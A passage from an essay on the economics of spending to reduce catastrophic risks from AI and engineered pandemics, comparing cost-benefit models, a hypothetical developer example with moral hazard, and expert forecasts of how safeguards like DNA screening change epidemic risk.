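Very effective spending lowers the bill slightly because there is soon little removable risk left.

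Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including starting risks between 0% and 2%. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, or roughly $2.3 trillion a year for the United States. But the best amount was zero in a third of the runs. He gives an approximate test for when spending is worthwhile at all:

ξ × T × W > 1

ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5 in the main estimate), and T is the number of years available (10). W is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, in years of GDP. Ten years from now, the rest of an average life will be worth about 120 years of consumption in today's terms, so W is 120 × 1% × 50%, or 0.6. The product of the three is 3, well above the cutoff. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be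 zero if the starting risk were 0.1%. Solving his full equation with the other main values puts the cutoff at a starting risk of about 0.24%.

Experts disagree about the risk by far more than that. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Estimates from the forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% for the years to 2030. Two people who accept everything else in the main estimate could therefore still disagree about whether to spend trillions of dollars or nothing.

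The effectiveness of spending is even less certain, because Jones assumed the 50% rather than measuring it in any safety programme. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a different model and also get a large number. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, even if the risk is as low as estimated by Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and well-known sceptic. But this is what society would pay for guaranteed safety, which no policy offers, so the figure is better read as a ceiling on the budget than as a recommendation.

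### A $400 billion package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley evaluate a list of actual measures using the cost-benefit rules that American agencies apply to roads and pollution. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people through nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI. They calculate from published estimates, mainly the philosopher Toby Ord's, that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade.

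They project that their package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Its value to Americans follows in four steps:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
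- At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The package passes the test even though the test counts no benefits to foreigners or future generations. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

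The cut of 0.1 points is a judgement, which they defend mainly as a low bar. It is 20 times the cut in Jones's model, where the first $400 billion lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.005 points under his main values. The two figures cover different dangers, but nobody has evidence that could explain a gap of that size.

The package also has little to do with AI. Its listed costs add up to about $320 billion, of which about $300 billion would pay for biological defences and at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. It is mostly pandemic preparation, and there is a good case for that. Shulman and Thornley point out that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and that pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the yearly cost of the defences. That argument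 doesn't depend on a forecast about AI, though the same defences would help against a pathogen designed with AI.

The AI part can justify its cost with a smaller reduction in risk because it is cheap. On the same conservative values, $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 65,000.

A budget on Jones's scale couldn't go mainly to AI safety research either. One per cent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year, 700 times Fox's estimate of what the whole world spends on alignment, and the field might struggle to use even a hundredth of that $280 billion. Most of the money would have to go to defences, backups and emergency services. Some of the spending might not come from a budget. Jones compares it with the response to COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by cutting back economic activity, to limit a disease with a death rate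 of about 0.3%. By the same count, the benefits that people lose when AI development slows down are also safety spending.

### One company and three ways to halve the loss

A hypothetical example helps show how to divide the money. A company could lose everything it owns, which is worth $100 billion. With no safety spending, its AI has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Each $1 billion a year that the company spends on safety divides that chance by e (about 2.72), so the first billion reduces the risk most.

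The company keeps spending until another dollar would save it less than a dollar. When the chance of catastrophe is 2%, another dollar cuts the company's own expected loss by $2, but that saving falls to $1 when the chance reaches 1%, so it stops there. Getting from 2% to 1% costs it $0.69 billion ($1 billion times the natural logarithm of 2). The public still faces a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $10 billion a year.

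A government could double what the company stands to lose, for example through a fine that its owners would have to help pay. It could fund research that makes each $1 billion spent divide the chance of catastrophe by e² (about 7.4) instead of e. Or it could prepare hospitals and power companies well enough to halve the damage.

| Policy | Company spends | Chance of disaster | Damage | Expected loss |
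|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.69 billion | 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Double the stake | $1.39 billion | 0.5% | $1 trillion | $5 billion |
| Double the effect of spending | $0.69 billion | 0.5% | $1 trillion | $5 billion |
| Halve the damage | $0.69 billion | 1% | $500 billion | $5 billion |
| All three | $1.04 billion | 0.25% | $500 billion | $1.25 billion |

As long as the company spends anything, one formula covers every row, with the money in billions:

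expected loss = damage ÷ (stake × effect)

Each policy halves the remaining loss, so the best one to fund first is the cheapest. The first policy funded saves $5 billion a year, the second saves $2.5 billion and the third saves $1.25 billion.

The value of one policy depends on which others the government can enact. Suppose penalties would cost $0.2 billion a year to enforce, research $1 billion and preparedness $2 billion. Even with the extra $0.69 billion the company would spend, penalties are the cheapest. Research is still worth funding once penalties are in place, but after both, preparedness would cost $2 billion to save $1.25 billion. If a veto blocks the penalties, the government should start with research, and preparedness is then worth funding too because it would save $2.5 billion.

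### When preparedness makes a company less careful

Preparedness works well in this example because halving the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion doesn't change how careful the company is, since it would lose everything in either disaster. A company rich enough to pay for the whole disaster would have less reason to be careful if the damage were halved.

| Company that bears the whole loss | Company spends | Chance of disaster | Damage | Expected loss |
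|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparedness | $3.00 billion | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| Preparedness | $2.30 billion | 0.2% | $500 billion | $1 billion |

This is moral hazard. The disaster would be half as bad but twice as likely, so the expected loss stays at $1 billion. The only gain is the $0.69 billion the company no longer spends on safety, and taxpayers in effect paid for it by buying the generators.

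The preparations are still worthwhile if they cost less than $0.69 billion, because they reduce the total cost of care and disasters. But they save far less than the $5 billion a year they saved when the company had only $100 billion at stake. Moral hazard is therefore a weaker objection to preparing for catastrophes that would bankrupt a developer than to preparing for accidents it could afford. A government that makes developers bear much more of the loss should expect less benefit from preparedness.

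As with insurance, the remedy is to check how careful the company is. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker found in a 1972 paper that insurance tends to discourage care when the insurer can't observe it. A regulator that could inspect a developer's safeguards could require the developer to keep spending $3 billion after the hospitals had bought their generators, which would reduce the expected loss to $0.5 billion.

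### Wrong probabilities, rivals and delays

The formula for the expected loss does not include the starting chance of 2%. If that chance were 4%, the company would spend more and still stop once the chance fell to 1%. This result depends on the company knowing the starting chance. If the company wrongly believed that a 2% chance was 0.5%, it would spend nothing, and the expected loss would be $20 billion. Doubling its stake or the effect of its spending would not change that. Of the three policies, only preparedness would help, by cutting the expected loss to $10 billion. A rule requiring a particular safeguard could also help if the regulator's estimate of the chance was better than the company's.

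Competition also makes safety more expensive. If each $1 billion of safety spending delayed products and lost the company another $1 billion in sales, the company would again spend nothing on safety. A national penalty also can't cover a foreign rival. With two identical companies, one of them abroad, the expected loss is about $20 billion. Doubling the domestic company's stake would reduce that to $15 billion. Published research that both companies used would reduce it to $10 billion, as would preparations that halved the damage from either company.

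Savings also depend on how soon a policy takes effect. Over ten years, a penalty that takes effect after one year would save $45 billion in expected losses, and research that takes five years would save $25 billion.

No one knows how much a real programme would do, either. The model assumes that a government can order the stake doubled and the damage halved. To set an actual budget with it, officials would need to know how much a particular law, grant or stockpile reduces a particular risk.

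### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

One of the few estimates of that kind comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated how that chance would change if AI gained certain abilities and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

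The figures below are the experts' medians, from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

| Scenario | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their frontier models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's restrictions. Laws would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders. Together these measures would reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which is about two-thirds of the total risk and nearly nine-tenths of the risk AI had added.

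The study allows a rough estimate in dollars. If each epidemic killed only 100,000 people, cutting the yearly chance of one by 0.85 percentage points would save 850 lives a year on average, worth $8.5 billion at $10 million each. The cut would be worth much more if epidemics were larger. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates how much AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. If AI made 10% more science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan attacks, the chance might rise from 0.15% to 1%. The report estimates that this increase, also 0.85 points, would cause 12,000 deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion. Its figure is higher almost entirely because it assumes that an average epidemic would kill more people.

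These are still opinions, and the forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Most of them thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Later the institute asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a laboratory trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks involved in making a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the three main tasks, against 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily be chance, and the virologists' predictions were the least accurate.

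After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what current models could do. The spread of opinion is a more lasting problem, because a median can hide large disagreements about what a safeguard is worth. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times higher.

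The DNA safeguard would also have to work in practice. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully, and finds that two decades of voluntary measures haven't achieved enough. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), scientists and former White House officials were still calling for compulsory screening. Keeping model weights private may be even harder, since Chinese developers publish many strong models.

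Even so, compulsory screening is a good candidate for early funding. It needs no scientific breakthrough and applies to a small number of suppliers. It would also work whichever AI model an attacker used.

### The estimates nobody has made

Both safeguards in the epidemic study are rules that companies would have to follow. There seems to be no comparable forecast for the other instruments: how much $1 billion of alignment grants would reduce the chance of losing control of an AI system, how many deaths faster detection and larger medicine stocks would prevent once an epidemic had started, or how much yearly audits would change the chance of a major cyberattack. The RAND and MIT-led surveys don't provide these forecasts either.

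Without such numbers, some people favour the areas where the least work has been done, on the theory that improvements there are cheapest. Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most for existential risk, but argues that extra effort would now do the most good by improving our ability to respond together when prevention fails. Most existing policy concerns prevention, and response is underfunded because everyone shares the benefits while a few organisations bear the costs. His proposed registry of emergency plans would be cheap to try because it needs little more than scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. But neglect is an unreliable guide, since people may neglect a problem either because they have overlooked cheap improvements or because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

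The Forecasting Research Institute could get better evidence by asking the same forecasters to compare three $1 billion programmes for one catastrophe. For an epidemic, the programmes might be enforcing DNA screening, researching how to make models refuse dangerous requests, and detecting outbreaks early while stockpiling protective equipment. The forecasters would estimate the expected deaths with none of the programmes, with each one alone and with all three. If all three together prevented far fewer deaths than the sum of their separate effects, the programmes would be substitutes, and the government should buy the best one first and then ask the forecasters again. The institute should repeat the exercise for a cyberattack and for a loss of control, because the best first purchase may differ.
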